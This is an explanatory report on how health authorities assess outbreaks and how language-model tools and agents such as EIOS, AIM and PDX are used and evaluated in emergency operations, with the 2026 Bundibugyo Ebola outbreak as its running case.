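# Language-Model Agents in Public-Health Emergency Operations: Automated Outbreak Risk Assessment and Its Safety

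## How health authorities assess an outbreak

When an outbreak, flood or chemical release threatens people's health, the responsible authority usually runs its response from a public-health emergency operations centre (EOC), the place and team that coordinate information, decisions and resources. Much of the work is reading and writing. Staff search news reports and clinicians' messages for signs of an outbreak, judge how dangerous it is, write up their judgement for officials, and repeat this when the numbers change. Health authorities have begun to give parts of this work to language models, and researchers are building agents that would do more of it unaided. Whether that is safe depends on how outbreak assessment works, including conventions of counting and wording that people outside public health rarely encounter.

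A language model is an AI system trained on text that produces text by predicting what comes next. An agent is a language model that plans several steps and carries them out with tools such as search, databases or email. In retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches documents relevant to a question and the model has to answer from them, so it can use that day's case reports, which were not in its training data. A hallucination is output that reads like fact but has no support in any source. In Healthbeat's *How AI can help strengthen emergency response to public health threats*, Jay Varma, a physician who has managed emergency responses in the United States and abroad, recommends AI for drafting but wants a skilled person to review and revise every text before it goes out, because the AI may hallucinate.

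### The emergency operations centre

The *Framework for a Public Health Emergency Operations Centre* (2015), published by the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, describes an emergency operations centre (EOC) as a temporary or permanent physical location. Some centres are now virtual. EOCs are common. WHO's *EOC-NET European Regional Forum strengthens collaboration for emergency preparedness* (2025) describes a European forum that brings together contacts from centres in 51 countries and territories.

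Most centres use an incident management system, a fixed set of roles that staff take on when the authority activates the centre. An incident manager commands the response and sets its objectives. Operations staff run the field work, such as contact tracing and vaccination, while planning staff collect information and write the situation reports. Logistics staff handle supplies and transport, and a fifth group handles administration and finance. The pace is hard on the people who write the reports and notes. Varma describes meetings as often as every eight hours, seven days a week, with updates arriving by email, text message, spreadsheet and hallway conversation. The notes often become the official record of the response, and lawyers and evaluators may rely on them later.

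The people who assess a risk often don't decide how to respond to it. They assign a risk level and recommend measures. An incident manager can act on some recommendations alone, but restricting travel or closing schools usually requires approval from a minister or someone more senior. During the Ebola outbreak of 2026, WHO (2026) advised the two affected countries to establish an emergency operations center under the authority of the head of state.

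### From a signal to a public notice

Health authorities detect outbreaks in two ways. In indicator-based surveillance, they routinely count cases of known diseases, using a written case definition to decide who counts as a case, and investigate if the count passes a set threshold. In event-based surveillance, they look for possible outbreaks in unstructured reports such as news, rumours and clinicians' messages. This can pick up a cluster that fits no familiar disease, which routine counts can miss because they only cover what someone has already decided to count. However, many of the signals turn out to be false alarms, as WHO notes in its manual *Rapid Risk Assessment of Acute Public Health Events* (2012).

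The first signal of the 2026 outbreak came from event-based surveillance. On 5 May, WHO's office in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) found social media reports of severe illness and deaths in Mongbwalu, a gold-mining area in Ituri province. WHO describes this in its rapid risk assessment of 22 May, reposted as *#Bundibugyo virus disease, #DRC (with exportation to #Uganda)* (2026). Four health workers had died within four days.

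A signal like this first goes through triage, a quick judgement of whether it is credible and could matter. In the 2012 manual, WHO suggests asking whether the report comes from an official source, whether several independent sources carry it, whether it gives a time, a place and the people involved, whether it describes the patients' symptoms, and whether anyone has reported a similar event before. A single yes is enough to make a real event more likely. For urgent cases, the *User manual for the Quick and Immediate Risk Assessment (QIRA) algorithm* now also provides WHO's short procedure, which officials may use even before they have fully verified the event. It covers the hazard, exposure, severity, potential spread and local capacity, and links the result to immediate actions agreed in advance.

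Verification took longer. A response team investigated on 13 May and identified 246 suspected cases from the previous weeks. A provincial laboratory ran a standard Ebola test on 20 samples, and all were negative. The national institute in Kinshasa then re-examined the samples and found a virus of the Ebola family in eight. Sequencing identified it as Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the one the standard test is designed to detect. An assessor who had taken the negative results as final would have dismissed a real outbreak. The DRC declared the outbreak on 15 May, the same day Uganda reported a case imported from across the border.

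WHO's own accounts of these days are inconsistent. Its first public notice gives 80 deaths among the 246 suspected cases, and the risk assessment gives 65. The notice counts cases and deaths up to 15 May and the risk assessment up to 13 May, which may explain the different death counts, but it is odd that the number of cases is the same. The notice gives 24 April as the day the first known patient fell ill, while the risk assessment gives it as the day that patient died. The notice also describes a "four-week detection gap" between 25 April and 14 May, although those dates are 19 days apart. Such inconsistencies are unsurprising when people write documents in a hurry from partial reports. A person or program copying a figure from an official page therefore has to include its date and definition, and the official source can still be wrong.

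Response and assessment then happened at the same time. Teams went to the affected zones, isolated patients, listed their contacts and assessed infection control in health facilities, but they could not reach some contacts because of conflict in the province. The outbreak still grew. In the fourth version of its assessment, WHO counted 4,566 confirmed cases and 2,128 deaths in the DRC by 13 August (WHO, 2026). Between 18 May and 28 August, WHO also detected 76 Ebola-related signals in 23 countries and territories, and someone had to check each one (WHO, 2026).

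WHO separates operational communication, between the assessment team and the agencies that act on its findings, from communication with the public, which is meant to tell people how large the risk is and what they can do about it. An authority may need to communicate with the public even when a reported event is false, as with a rumour of smallpox. WHO shares summaries of its assessments internationally on a secure site for national contacts and, where appropriate, on its public Disease Outbreak News page. The situation report in WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026) gave suspected and confirmed cases separately, with a warning to interpret both cautiously.

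### WHO's rapid risk assessment

A rapid risk assessment is a short, documented judgement of how likely an event is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. The team makes it early and revises it often. They start by choosing a specific question, such as how likely cholera is to spread further in a particular camp and what would follow if it did. WHO then divides the work into three assessments, which overlap in practice.

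In the hazard assessment, the team identifies what is causing the illness. If there is no laboratory result, the team lists the possible causes and ranks them, much as a doctor does from a patient's symptoms. In the exposure assessment, the team estimates how many people have been exposed to the hazard and how many of those are susceptible, using information such as the route of transmission, the incubation period and vaccination. The context assessment covers the surrounding conditions that could raise or lower the risk, such as the state of local clinics, malnutrition, climate, transport links and beliefs about illness. WHO warns that people with scientific training tend to concentrate on the hazard and neglect the context.

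The team uses this evidence to estimate likelihood and consequences, each on a five-grade scale. WHO suggests probabilities for the likelihood grades: "very unlikely" is below 5%, "unlikely" 5–29%, "likely" 30–69%, "highly likely" 70–94% and "almost certain" 95% or more. The consequence grades run from minimal to severe and cover disruption and cost as well as illness and death. The team then looks up the two grades on a matrix, with likelihood on one side and consequences on the other, to find one of four risk levels, each of which implies a different response.

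| Risk level | What the authority does, according to WHO |
|---|---|
| Low | Manages the event through standard protocols and routine programmes |
| Moderate | Assigns responsibilities for the response; adds specific monitoring or control measures |
| High | Brings in senior management; may set up a command structure; adds a range of controls, some with significant consequences |
| Very high | Responds at once, even outside working hours; sets up command within hours; very probably imposes measures with serious consequences |

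The risk level is the expert opinion of the assessment team. Most assessments of acute events are qualitative, and WHO describes the matrix as a visual aid to discussion. One of the matrix's two versions has no sharp boundaries between levels. WHO says in *Rapid risk assessment* that it standardised its procedure to make results as objective and reproducible as possible, but two competent teams could still place the same event in different cells.

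In WHO's worked example, a poor border area reports 22 cases of severe respiratory disease and seven deaths over 17 days. New cases are still appearing, nobody knows the cause or how it spreads, and mild cases are probably going undetected, so the team considers further cases highly likely. The consequences would be severe because many of the patients have died, the health system is already struggling, and the disease could cross the border. The team rates the risk as high, but with only low to medium confidence, because the report comes from one local health worker who may not have examined the patients.

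Confidence is how far the team trusts the information behind its assessment. It is rated from very low to very high and stated separately from the risk level. For example, the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional office for the Americas, rated the risk from the Bundibugyo outbreak to its own region as low with high confidence in its *Public health risk assessment related to Ebola disease due to Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Low confidence does not make an assessment bad, since early information is usually poor. However, WHO adds in its May assessment that poor information may itself raise the perceived risk, so a "high" risk level can partly reflect a lack of information.

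A risk level also needs a place and a date. On 15 May WHO rated the risk within the DRC as high. A week later it raised this to very high, mainly because the outbreak had spread from a few health zones to 16 across three provinces, in an area with armed conflict, and there was no licensed vaccine for this virus. The regional level stayed at high and the global level was low. By August WHO rated the regional level as low, but the region no longer included the neighbouring countries, which now had their own category and were still at high.

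Countries also do their own assessments. WHO's *Member State Rapid Risk Assessment tool* (2026), released in March, provides a worksheet and an output sheet for events that may be serious and whose response no existing procedure prescribes. The steps are close to those of 2012, with more room to record what the team does not know.

### The duty to notify

The International Health Regulations are the treaty under which countries report dangerous health events to WHO. Governments amended them in June 2024, and the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the changes. Local health workers must report essential information immediately. An intermediate authority, such as a province, assesses reported events and passes urgent ones to the national authority, which must be able to assess every urgent report within 48 hours. If an event may be a public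 health emergency of international concern, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment.

The 24-hour notification period starts at the assessment, not the first signal, so slow verification can delay notification for a long time. WHO cites delays in verifying the first signal as one reason for its higher risk level in May. The national authorities notified WHO of laboratory-confirmed cases nine days after the social media reports. A tool that speeds up assessment would start the 24-hour period sooner.

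Officials use the decision instrument in Annex 2 of the Regulations to decide whether an event is notifiable. Countries must report even one case of smallpox, wild-type polio, SARS or human influenza of a new subtype. For a second list of diseases, which includes cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, officials must answer four questions: whether the public health impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO. Officials ask the same questions about other events of potential international concern, including those of unknown cause, and the 2024 text specifically adds clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause. If a country has too little information to answer the questions,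 it "should" (previously "may") keep WHO advised and consult it.

WHO's Director-General determines whether an event is an international emergency after consulting the country concerned and a committee of experts. The amendments add a higher category, the pandemic emergency, for a communicable disease that is spreading widely between countries, overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies, or is at high risk of doing so, and that needs coordinated international action. On 16 May 2026 the Director-General determined that the Bundibugyo outbreak was an international emergency but, according to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, not a pandemic emergency. Six days later WHO rated the global risk as low. These statements are compatible because an outbreak can need international help without threatening most of the world, but a reader or a summarising program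 could easily take one of them for a mistake.

### An invented cluster

In an invented example, a provincial hospital reports a cluster of 40 cases of encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain. Laboratory tests have confirmed 12 of the cases, and six patients have died.

| Invented encephalitis cluster | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory-confirmed | 12 | 5 |
| Not confirmed | 28 | 1 |
| All | 40 | 6 |

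The 28 unconfirmed patients have symptoms that meet the case definition. Some may turn out to have another disease, and others may move up a row when their test results arrive. Five deaths occurred among the 12 cases and six among all 40, so dividing the deaths in one row by the cases in another gives the wrong percentage.

The evidence for an assessment would be spread across many offices. For Japanese encephalitis, a viral infection spread by mosquitoes, WHO lists hospital records, mosquito trapping, surveys of pigs and water birds, vaccination coverage, rainfall and maps of standing water among the possible sources. Encephalitis itself is on neither of the Annex 2 lists, although West Nile fever, which can cause it, is on the second. If the cluster could be of international concern, an official would have to work through the four questions, perhaps before most of the laboratory results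 were in.

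## What language-model agents do in emergency operations centres

An official dealing with the invented encephalitis cluster could use a language model in several ways. They could paste the hospital's figures into a drafting tool and ask for a paragraph for the situation report. The official chooses every step, and the tool can only return text. They could ask a question-answering assistant with access to the case records how many laboratory-confirmed patients have died. The assistant looks up the records, answers (five of 12, if it counts only the confirmed cases) and waits for the next question. Or they could tell an agent to assess the cluster. The agent might query the laboratory database, look for mosquito-trapping results, compare the rainfall with other years, write an assessment and email it to the incident manager, choosing those steps itself.

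Yang, Shan and colleagues, in *AI Agents and Epidemic Intelligence on Respiratory Infectious Diseases* (2026), define an agent in much the same way. Their examples of an agent's actions include running a transmission model and drafting an alert to the health authorities.

The number of steps a system chooses doesn't determine what it is allowed to do. An agent that can only read a few databases may mislead its user, but it can't change a record or send a warning. A simple script that posts every risk score above some threshold on a public website chooses no steps, but it issues advisories. A product's name is a poor guide to both, so an authority needs to know which steps the software chooses and which tools and accounts it can access.

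### A scale of delegated tasks

An authority gives up more judgement when it hands some outbreak assessment tasks to a machine than when it hands over others. The table starts with the tasks that involve giving up the least judgement.

| Task | What the system decides in the encephalitis example |
|---|---|
| Collecting | Which reports from the province reach the staff at all |
| Extracting | Which figure in a report is the number of confirmed cases |
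| Summarising | Which facts the reader needs and which to leave out |
| Drafting an assessment | How the evidence on hazard, exposure and context fits together |
| Proposing a risk level | Whether the risk is moderate or high |
| Recommending a response | Whether to vaccinate, spray against mosquitoes or wait for more results |
| Issuing it | Whether the advisory goes out, when, and to whom |

A system that exercises less judgement can sometimes do more harm. A collecting system that drops the only report from a remote mining town can do more damage than a system that proposes the wrong risk level to an experienced team, because the team can challenge the risk level but never sees the missing report.

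The tasks also overlap, so a model that the authority asked only to write a draft can end up assessing the risk. WHO attaches probabilities to its likelihood grades, so a model that writes "highly likely" because the phrase reads well has put the chance at 70–94%. If the next sentence calls the consequences severe, the two statements together nearly determine the risk level.

### Collecting reports

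The most widely used system, WHO's Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), does the task that requires the least judgement, which is scanning news, social media and other public sources for signs of unusual health events. More than 125 countries and 30 regional and international organisations use it, according to allAfrica's *WHO Pandemic Hub Sets Ambitious Goal to Detect New Outbreaks* (2026). *Building the future of public health intelligence*, a report on a 2024 meeting about the system, dates the initiative to the end of 2017, so it predates today's chatbots.

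It has since moved a little up the scale. Slides by Oliver Morgan, who heads WHO's Hub for Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence in Berlin, describe plans for a second version (Morgan, 2025). The plans include search by meaning, anomaly detection, and "abstractive" summaries, which paraphrase the source text. Software would also transcribe radio broadcasts in languages such as Swahili, Arabic and French and search the text for possible signals. This could pick up news from rural communities that never appears online. WHO launched the latest version in 2025.

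There is some evidence that EIOS helps. *Artificial intelligence for coordinating vaccine design, antiviral discovery, and real-world monitoring* reports that South Korea's disease control agency detected 425 events around the world while trying the system from June to October 2023. The agency found eight of these an average of 20 days before WHO listed them on its website. However, those eight are less than 2% of the total, and the figures don't show how many of the other events were false alarms or how many real events the agency missed.

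In an ICT&health interview, *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026), Etien Luc Koua, who manages health emergency intelligence at WHO's African office, credits epidemic intelligence with cutting the time to detect an outbreak from seven days to two. Of the 47 countries in WHO's African region, 44 now use EIOS. But better laboratories and shared case databases also speed up detection, and the figure doesn't separate their effect from that of the scanning software.

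### Drafting documents

In May 2025, WHO's office for the Eastern Mediterranean launched the All-Hazard Information Management (AIM) Toolkit, which uses generative AI to draft the documents that authorities need early in an emergency. The toolkit stores background data on each country, technical guidance and standard procedures. AI fills in its templates for risk assessments, situation analyses and response plans to suit the country and hazard. The toolkit can also look for gaps in a document. WHO (2025) said that the toolkit would cut the time to produce these documents "from weeks to minutes" and give experts more time for analysis and strategy.

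AIM belongs at the drafting step of the scale. It may belong one step further if it also fills in the risk level, but WHO did not specify at the launch whether it does.

The "weeks" seem to refer to a response plan or a full situation analysis, where the time saved could be large. They can hardly refer to urgent risk assessments, since WHO rated the Bundibugyo outbreak on the day the DRC declared it. The "minutes" presumably cover only the machine's work, because someone still has to read the result.

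WHO planned to add real-time health data in later versions, which suggests that the first version worked mainly from guidance and background information. This information is useful for the context assessment, which scientifically trained staff tend to neglect, but less useful for the hazard and exposure assessments. Those depend on the latest cases and laboratory results, which staff would have had to supply themselves.

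WHO reported at the launch that AIM had already produced situation analyses and response frameworks in real emergencies, but did not name the emergencies. Staff from health ministries and WHO country offices later met in Amman, Jordan, from 1 to 4 December 2025 to learn to use the toolkit and suggest changes. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), a European Union agency, helped run the workshop. Two of the four days covered AI in general, including how to write prompts, manage risks and choose between open-source and commercial systems, according to ECDC's *Regional workshop strengthens AI literacy for emergency management*. Enrique Delgado of ECDC told participants that the most important question was how much uncertainty they were willing to accept.

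By April 2026, WHO had trained people from 20 countries on AIM, according to its announcement of a network for sharing tested guidance on AI in emergencies (WHO, 2026). The announcement adds situation reports and monitoring tools to the list of documents AIM helps to produce.

### Answering officials' questions

WHO's African office launched the Preparedness Data Exchange (PDX) on 3 March 2026, according to WHO's *Programmes and Clusters News*. WHO's *From data to decisions* describes it as a platform that combines risk scores, climate data, laboratory trends, staffing figures, media reports and information from emergency operations. Officials can question an AI assistant in plain language, and it answers from WHO datasets and cites them. They might use the answers to decide where to store supplies or send response teams. WHO adds that epidemiologists "remain central to interpretation".

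The assistant extracts and summarises information, and it also scores risk. Scoring requires more judgement because a score is close to a proposed risk level, and WHO's formal assessments leave that judgement to a team. An official who asks for a summary and also receives a score may not notice that the software has done two different tasks.

Other assistants of this type are at earlier stages. Morgan's slides include a "Data Chat" for asking questions about surveillance data. Africa CDC, the African Union's public-health agency, has announced a portal with a chatbot, translation and document comparison, and ITWeb Africa's *Africa CDC to launch AI platform for info sharing* reports pilots in some countries. *Demo Knowledge Hub AI Assistant*, a demonstration by the software company Dimagi, answers questions about two Africa CDC documents and four weeks of mpox case data. This is so little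 material that a sceptical user could check an answer by reading the documents. Citations matter more in PDX because nobody could check its answers that way.

### AI in the 2026 Ebola response

Much of the software used in the Ebola response involves little or no AI. Koua's list includes a shared database that shows new laboratory results the same day, phone and tablet forms for following up contacts, and a system that stores and sorts alerts from the community. Staff also use EIOS daily to look for new signals in affected and unaffected provinces.

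AI is also used to write situation reports. According to Euronews' *AI in healthcare* (2026), a report that used to take a day now takes an hour, although experts warn of opaque systems and unresolved risks. The Spanish edition, Euronews' *La IA optimiza la respuesta contra el ébola en la RDC* (2026), names WHO and Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, as working with AI on the Ebola response in the DRC. The time saved matters to people who may have to update officials every eight hours, but the net saving depends on how long it takes to trace each figure to its source. WHO documents in May gave different numbers of deaths, and a program can copy either one.

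On 15 May, PDX put the probability of Ebola spreading from the DRC into Uganda at 80%, according to WHO Foundation's *Why AI Will Speed up the Next Ebola Response* (2026). Ugandan laboratories then confirmed further cases, which the foundation, which raises money for WHO, treats as proof of the signal's strength. This is weak evidence, because Uganda reported its first imported case on the same day as the forecast, so officials can't have had much warning from it. One success is also little evidence that PDX is well calibrated. If it is, about four in five of the events it rates at 80% should occur, and checking that takes many forecasts, including the ones that fail.

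For Ebola, PDX combines known risk factors, such as the bushmeat trade, deforestation, people's movements and places where the virus has previously crossed from animals to people. The foundation says the platform cannot diagnose an outbreak, and laboratories still have to identify the virus.

No system detected this outbreak at the start. Genetic sequencing later indicated that it had begun in February, more than two months before WHO's office found the social media reports from Mongbwalu. Bagalwa and Banchereau (2026) report in *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* that some early cases were recorded as malaria or typhoid. Software that scans text can only work with what people have written down, and the recorded diagnoses in these cases were wrong.

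WHO's launch announcements for AIM and PDX describe what the tools are for but give no error rates and no comparison with documents that staff wrote without AI. An authority deciding whether to adopt either tool therefore can't tell from the announcements how often it will be wrong. According to TechTrendsKE's *Public Health Is Becoming One of AI's Earliest Real-World Uses in Africa* (2026), many of these tools are at an early stage, and their effectiveness is likely to become clear only through repeated use in different emergencies. Adoption also depends on more than test results. *Leveraging AI for infectious disease modelling and public health decision making* summarises a WHO forum whose participants wanted tools that people can audit, move between settings and run on local data and infrastructure.

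### The argument from speed and staff shortage

Supporters of these tools usually cite the workload first. In Healthbeat, Varma recalls from his time as an incident manager how quickly the volume of information, decisions and coordination overwhelmed health agencies. The WHO Foundation counted more than 90 simultaneous outbreaks in Africa in June 2026. Software can process text continuously and in many languages, so collecting and summarising information are obvious tasks for it.

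But software also gives analysts more to read. Users of the first version of EIOS complained of information overload, according to Morgan's slides. Yang and colleagues warn of "alert fatigue", in which analysts who receive too many false alarms begin to ignore the real ones. Software that collects more reports therefore helps only if it also filters them well, which means deciding which ones nobody will read.

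Emergency teams also have too few people. Morgan describes teams with few analysts of their own and decision-makers who are far removed from the analysis. Ahmed Zouiten, the acting regional emergency director when AIM was launched, said staff were "constantly asked to do better with less". TechTrendsKE argues that, with foreign aid less predictable, AI attracts African governments because it might extend their capacity for analysis without a similar increase in staff. Two months before AIM's launch, the *BMJ Global Health* article *Artificial intelligence as a tool for enhancing the performance of public health* (Cegolon, Bellizzi and Maher, 2025) presented AI as a way to improve EOCs.

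This argument is sound but incomplete, because the tools also need scarce people. The WHO Foundation names money, AI engineering skills and cloud storage as the main limits on extending PDX to all 47 countries. Yang and colleagues add that running large models around the clock is expensive, and that staff who depend on them for years may lose the ability to interpret raw signals. Drafts also save time only if staff can check them faster than they could write them.

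The harm caused by delay is the strongest part of the case. In August, as responders in the DRC struggled to catch up with the outbreak, WHO's regional director for Africa, Mohamed Yakub Janabi, said that "the virus is ahead of us". A response that began a few weeks earlier could have saved many lives.

It is less clear that language models would have done so. Bagalwa and Banchereau attribute the late start partly to wrong diagnoses and to tests for the more common type of Ebola, and they describe later problems such as strikes by unpaid health workers, threats from rebels and unpaved roads. Faster drafting solves none of these. Even Yang and colleagues, who favour agents, write that authorities often fail to act early because of bureaucracy and a lack of political will. The best hope was probably in data collection, where software might have connected deaths that separate clinics had each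 blamed on malaria. Koua says forecasting models now help verify clusters of unexplained deaths, which is a similar task.

### WHO's 24-hour goal

In October 2026, WHO set a target for every country to be able, by 2030, to detect and understand a new health threat within 24 hours of its appearance. The target is part of the Berlin Hub's strategy for 2026–2030, *Public health intelligence for a safer world* (WHO, 2026).

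AI is only part of the strategy, which has five initiatives, according to allAfrica. One is EIOS, and the others are a network for sequencing pathogens, a pool of more than 2,000 experts in modelling and data science, support for national surveillance in more than 83 countries, and a new programme of secure systems for sharing and analysing data. The new programme is also meant to support the responsible adoption of AI. WHO acknowledges that the strategy needs sustained investment and cooperation.

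Whether the goal is achievable depends on when a threat is considered to "appear". The WHO Foundation writes that WHO declared an international emergency within a day of detecting the Bundibugyo outbreak, which is true if detection means the laboratory result. The declaration came 11 days after the first social media reports and at least two and a half months after the first infections.

A system such as EIOS could help a country meet WHO's 24-hour goal, perhaps often, if the 24 hours begin with the first public report. But a country could then meet the goal even in an outbreak that had been spreading unnoticed since February. If the 24 hours begin with the first infection, no software can meet the goal for a disease like Ebola, because patients usually have no symptoms for several days. The goal also requires understanding the outbreak, which can be difficult. In May, identifying the virus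 that was killing people in Ituri took a field team, a second laboratory and genetic sequencing.

### Decision support as a fourth pillar

AIM and PDX, as WHO describes them, leave the choice of response to people. WHO's Berlin Hub is also building a pandemic simulator, still a prototype, that compares outbreak scenarios to help officials find effective control measures. Yang and colleagues propose going further in a conceptual framework published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. They describe epidemic intelligence, the work of turning signs of disease into warnings, as surveillance, risk evaluation and early warning, and they would add a fourth part, decision support, in which agents recommend what to do. The software would find threats and send proposals to officials without their having to query a dashboard. Yang and colleagues illustrate the framework with an invented outbreak.

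In one example, a surveillance agent detects a cluster of social media posts about severe coughs and dying poultry in one province. It links them to a rise in RNA from an unidentified virus in the local wastewater. A risk evaluation agent then retrieves data on the population's immunity to influenza, checks how many intensive care beds are free, and runs a transmission simulation. It calculates that each infected person could soon be infecting more than 2.5 others and classifies the event as "high risk". An early warning agent drafts a technical alert for the local disease control centres and a plain-language advisory for community health workers, and holds both for a person to verify.

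Finally, a decision support agent searches a database of interventions and ranks three of them. It recommends closing the district's live poultry markets immediately, moving antiviral drugs in from a neighbouring province, and starting fever screening at transport hubs. Officials receive the list with citations to clinical protocols.

The example has a gap between its first two steps. The virus in the wastewater is unidentified, but the risk evaluation agent looks up immunity to influenza. Influenza is a reasonable guess when poultry are dying, but no agent marks it as a guess, and nobody samples a patient or a bird. The risk level, the alert and the choice of interventions may all depend on that guess. The provincial laboratory in Ituri made a similar mistake when it tested for the usual kind of Ebola. Citations would not expose a wrong guess, since each protocol could be sound for influenza.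 One of Morgan's slides is titled "Verification and Epidemiological Understanding will Always Require Field Investigation", and the example would be more convincing if it included one.

Most of the evidence Yang and colleagues collect is about earlier detection. One study they cite found signals in social media about 7.6 days ahead of official data. In another, machine learning gave warnings about five days earlier than conventional thresholds and caught every outbreak, while the thresholds caught 71%. These results support the surveillance pillar, but the fourth pillar needs evidence about the quality of an agent's recommendations, which these studies don't measure.

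Yang and colleagues make human approval a legal and safety requirement before anyone acts on an agent's recommendation, and they describe agents as analytical partners. But they also suggest that agents could issue graded alerts before official verification and gain autonomy as confidence in the system grows. An alert can change what people do even without a recommendation, so an authority following this plan would have to decide whether alerts also need human approval.

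Yang and colleagues want language-model agents to go through trials before emergency operations centres use them. An agent would run alongside the existing system in real time without releasing its alerts, and staff would compare its output with what happened. Yang and colleagues prefer this to testing on past outbreaks, because a language model's training data may already include how those outbreaks ended.

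## How well experimental systems have performed

The silent trial that Yang and colleagues propose would be a live evaluation. Such trials are slow because researchers must wait for outbreaks to occur, so they usually start with quicker tests. They give a system old reports whose contents experts have already recorded, scenarios the researchers have written themselves, or a simulated epidemic.

| Type of evaluation | What the system works on | What a good result can show |
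|---|---|---|
| Retrospective | Reports or data from past outbreaks | The output matches what experts recorded or what happened |
| Simulated | Invented scenarios, or an epidemic generated by a computer model | The output is good by the standards of whoever wrote the scenario or the model |
| Live | An event that is still under way | The system copes with incomplete and changing information |

A silent live trial can show whether a system's assessments would have been right, but not whether officials would have taken them into account or made better decisions, because nobody acts on the output. Studying those effects requires staff to use the system in their work.

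Most of the tests below used models from 2023 to 2025. Current models are considerably more capable and would probably extract facts and draft plans better. But several of the tests also have design problems that using a newer model would not fix.

### Extracting facts from reports

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, has published the most detailed accuracy figures. *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph* (Consoli, Coletti and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that runs every night. It extracts the disease, country, date, and numbers of cases and deaths from new items in WHO's Disease Outbreak News and adds them to a public dataset of about 2,900 outbreak events.

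Three open models, Mistral-7B-OpenOrca, Zephyr-7B-Beta and Meta-Llama-3-70B-Instruct, extract the data using the same prompt, with instructions not to invent anything and to answer "None" if an item is missing. The program then takes a majority vote. If the models give 15, 17 and 15 cases, it records 15. Before voting on names, it has to match synonyms such as "dengue" and "breakbone fever". If a report is longer than about 6,000 words, the models summarise it in pieces before extracting anything, so a figure can be lost in the summary.

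Voting works best when the models make different mistakes. Two of these three models derive from the same base model, Mistral 7B, so they may well share some errors and outvote the much larger Llama model when it is right.

Consoli and colleagues tested the method on 171 reports that experts had annotated by hand. Precision is the share of extracted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the experts' answers that the system finds. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is low if either is low.

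| Item | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.988 | 0.931 | 0.962 |
| Date | 0.928 | 0.813 | 0.869 |
| Disease | 0.794 | 0.988 | 0.851 |
| Confirmed cases | 0.788 | 0.591 | 0.658 |

The system is very good at naming the country and much worse at counting cases. About one in five of the case counts it gave was wrong, and it missed about two in five of the counts the experts had recorded. (The published F1 scores don't quite follow from the published precision and recall. For cases the formula gives 0.675, but case counts come last either way.)

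Voting helped less with case counts than might be expected. Llama alone had a precision of 0.722 and a recall of 0.590, so voting removed some wrong numbers but found almost no additional right ones. GPT-4, a commercial model, scored about the same as Llama when Consoli and colleagues gave it three worked examples. Part of the difficulty is probably that a report can contain more than one case count. The invented encephalitis cluster has two, 12 and 40, and a model has to pick the one the question is about.

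The test didn't cover deaths because the experts had not annotated them. Consoli and colleagues expect similar performance on deaths because the task is similar, which is a reasonable guess. But an authority needs both case and death counts to calculate how deadly a disease is, and case counts had the lowest score in the test.

A regression comparing the extracted yearly totals for MERS, a respiratory disease, in Saudi Arabia with WHO's confirmed totals gave a slope with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.62, where exact agreement would give a slope of 1. The interval was 0.30 to 0.69 without 2013, when the notices may have mixed possible cases with confirmed ones. The dataset therefore follows the general course of the epidemic but is a poor source for the number of cases.

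The Joint Research Centre (JRC) has since reported on a wider range of prototypes in *The Digital Health Perspectives*, a technical report published in July 2026. It covers retrieval systems that assemble "storylines" of health threats and models fine-tuned (trained further) on outbreak reports. Its listed limitations include hallucinations and slow updating of the models' knowledge. On 28 August the JRC announced that exploratory research had shown AI could synthesise scattered outbreak information faster than manual review. Faster synthesis is not necessarily more accurate, and the 2025 test of the voting system did not compare its speed with that of human readers. According to the JRC's *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026), people must still oversee such tools before anyone uses them in real surveillance.

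Disease Outbreak News is also fairly easy material, because WHO has already decided that each event deserves a notice. *EpiGator* (Wu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) starts at an earlier stage, with streams of news articles. The system filters articles by keyword, and a fine-tuned language model then picks out those relevant to ongoing outbreaks. It then extracts the details of each event without worked examples, groups articles about the same event, and writes one summary per group.

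Wu and colleagues compare the system's output with outbreak reports by medical specialists. This is a sensible test of the summaries, but it doesn't measure whether the system can find outbreaks the specialists missed. Another weakness is that the system filters articles by keyword before passing them to the language model. The first reports of an unfamiliar disease may well lack the expected keywords, in which case even a very good model would never receive them.

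### Several agents under a manager

An assessor also has to compare sources. *ARIES* (Wattamwar and Akwafuo, 2026) divides this work among agents in a hierarchy modelled on an emergency operations centre. A manager agent splits the user's question into parts and sends them to three others. One searches PubMed, an index of biomedical papers; another queries a statistical database of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC); and the third retrieves WHO's outbreak notices. The manager checks their results for contradictions, such as a "low risk" notice from WHO during a jump in US deaths, and writes a briefing.

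Looking for contradictions is useful, but the manager also has to know which apparent contradictions are real. For example, WHO declared the Bundibugyo outbreak an emergency and rated its global risk as low, and both judgments were correct.

Wattamwar and Akwafuo's test consisted of one question, about the spread of clade Ib, a variant of the mpox virus, outside the regions where it usually occurs. They ran the question with four combinations of OpenAI models and compared the answers' length and number of sources.

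| Manager | Other agents | Words | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 323 | 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | o3 | 2,962 | 20 |
| GPT-5.1-mini | o4-mini | 2,125 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 | 734 | 6 |

They preferred the longest answer, which may have been the best, but neither column measures accuracy. An incident manager with a meeting every eight hours may not want a 3,000-word answer.

The printed outputs have problems that these counts don't measure. One GPT-4o answer lists three papers from 2022 that can't be about clade Ib, which researchers first described in 2024. Another has placeholders such as "Link to relevant studies" instead of links. The answers also disagree about community transmission. The GPT-4o version describes it as emerging and calls the risk moderate, while the version with GPT-5.1 as manager finds only limited documentation of sustained community transmission. The test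 has no reference answer, so it can't show which is more accurate.

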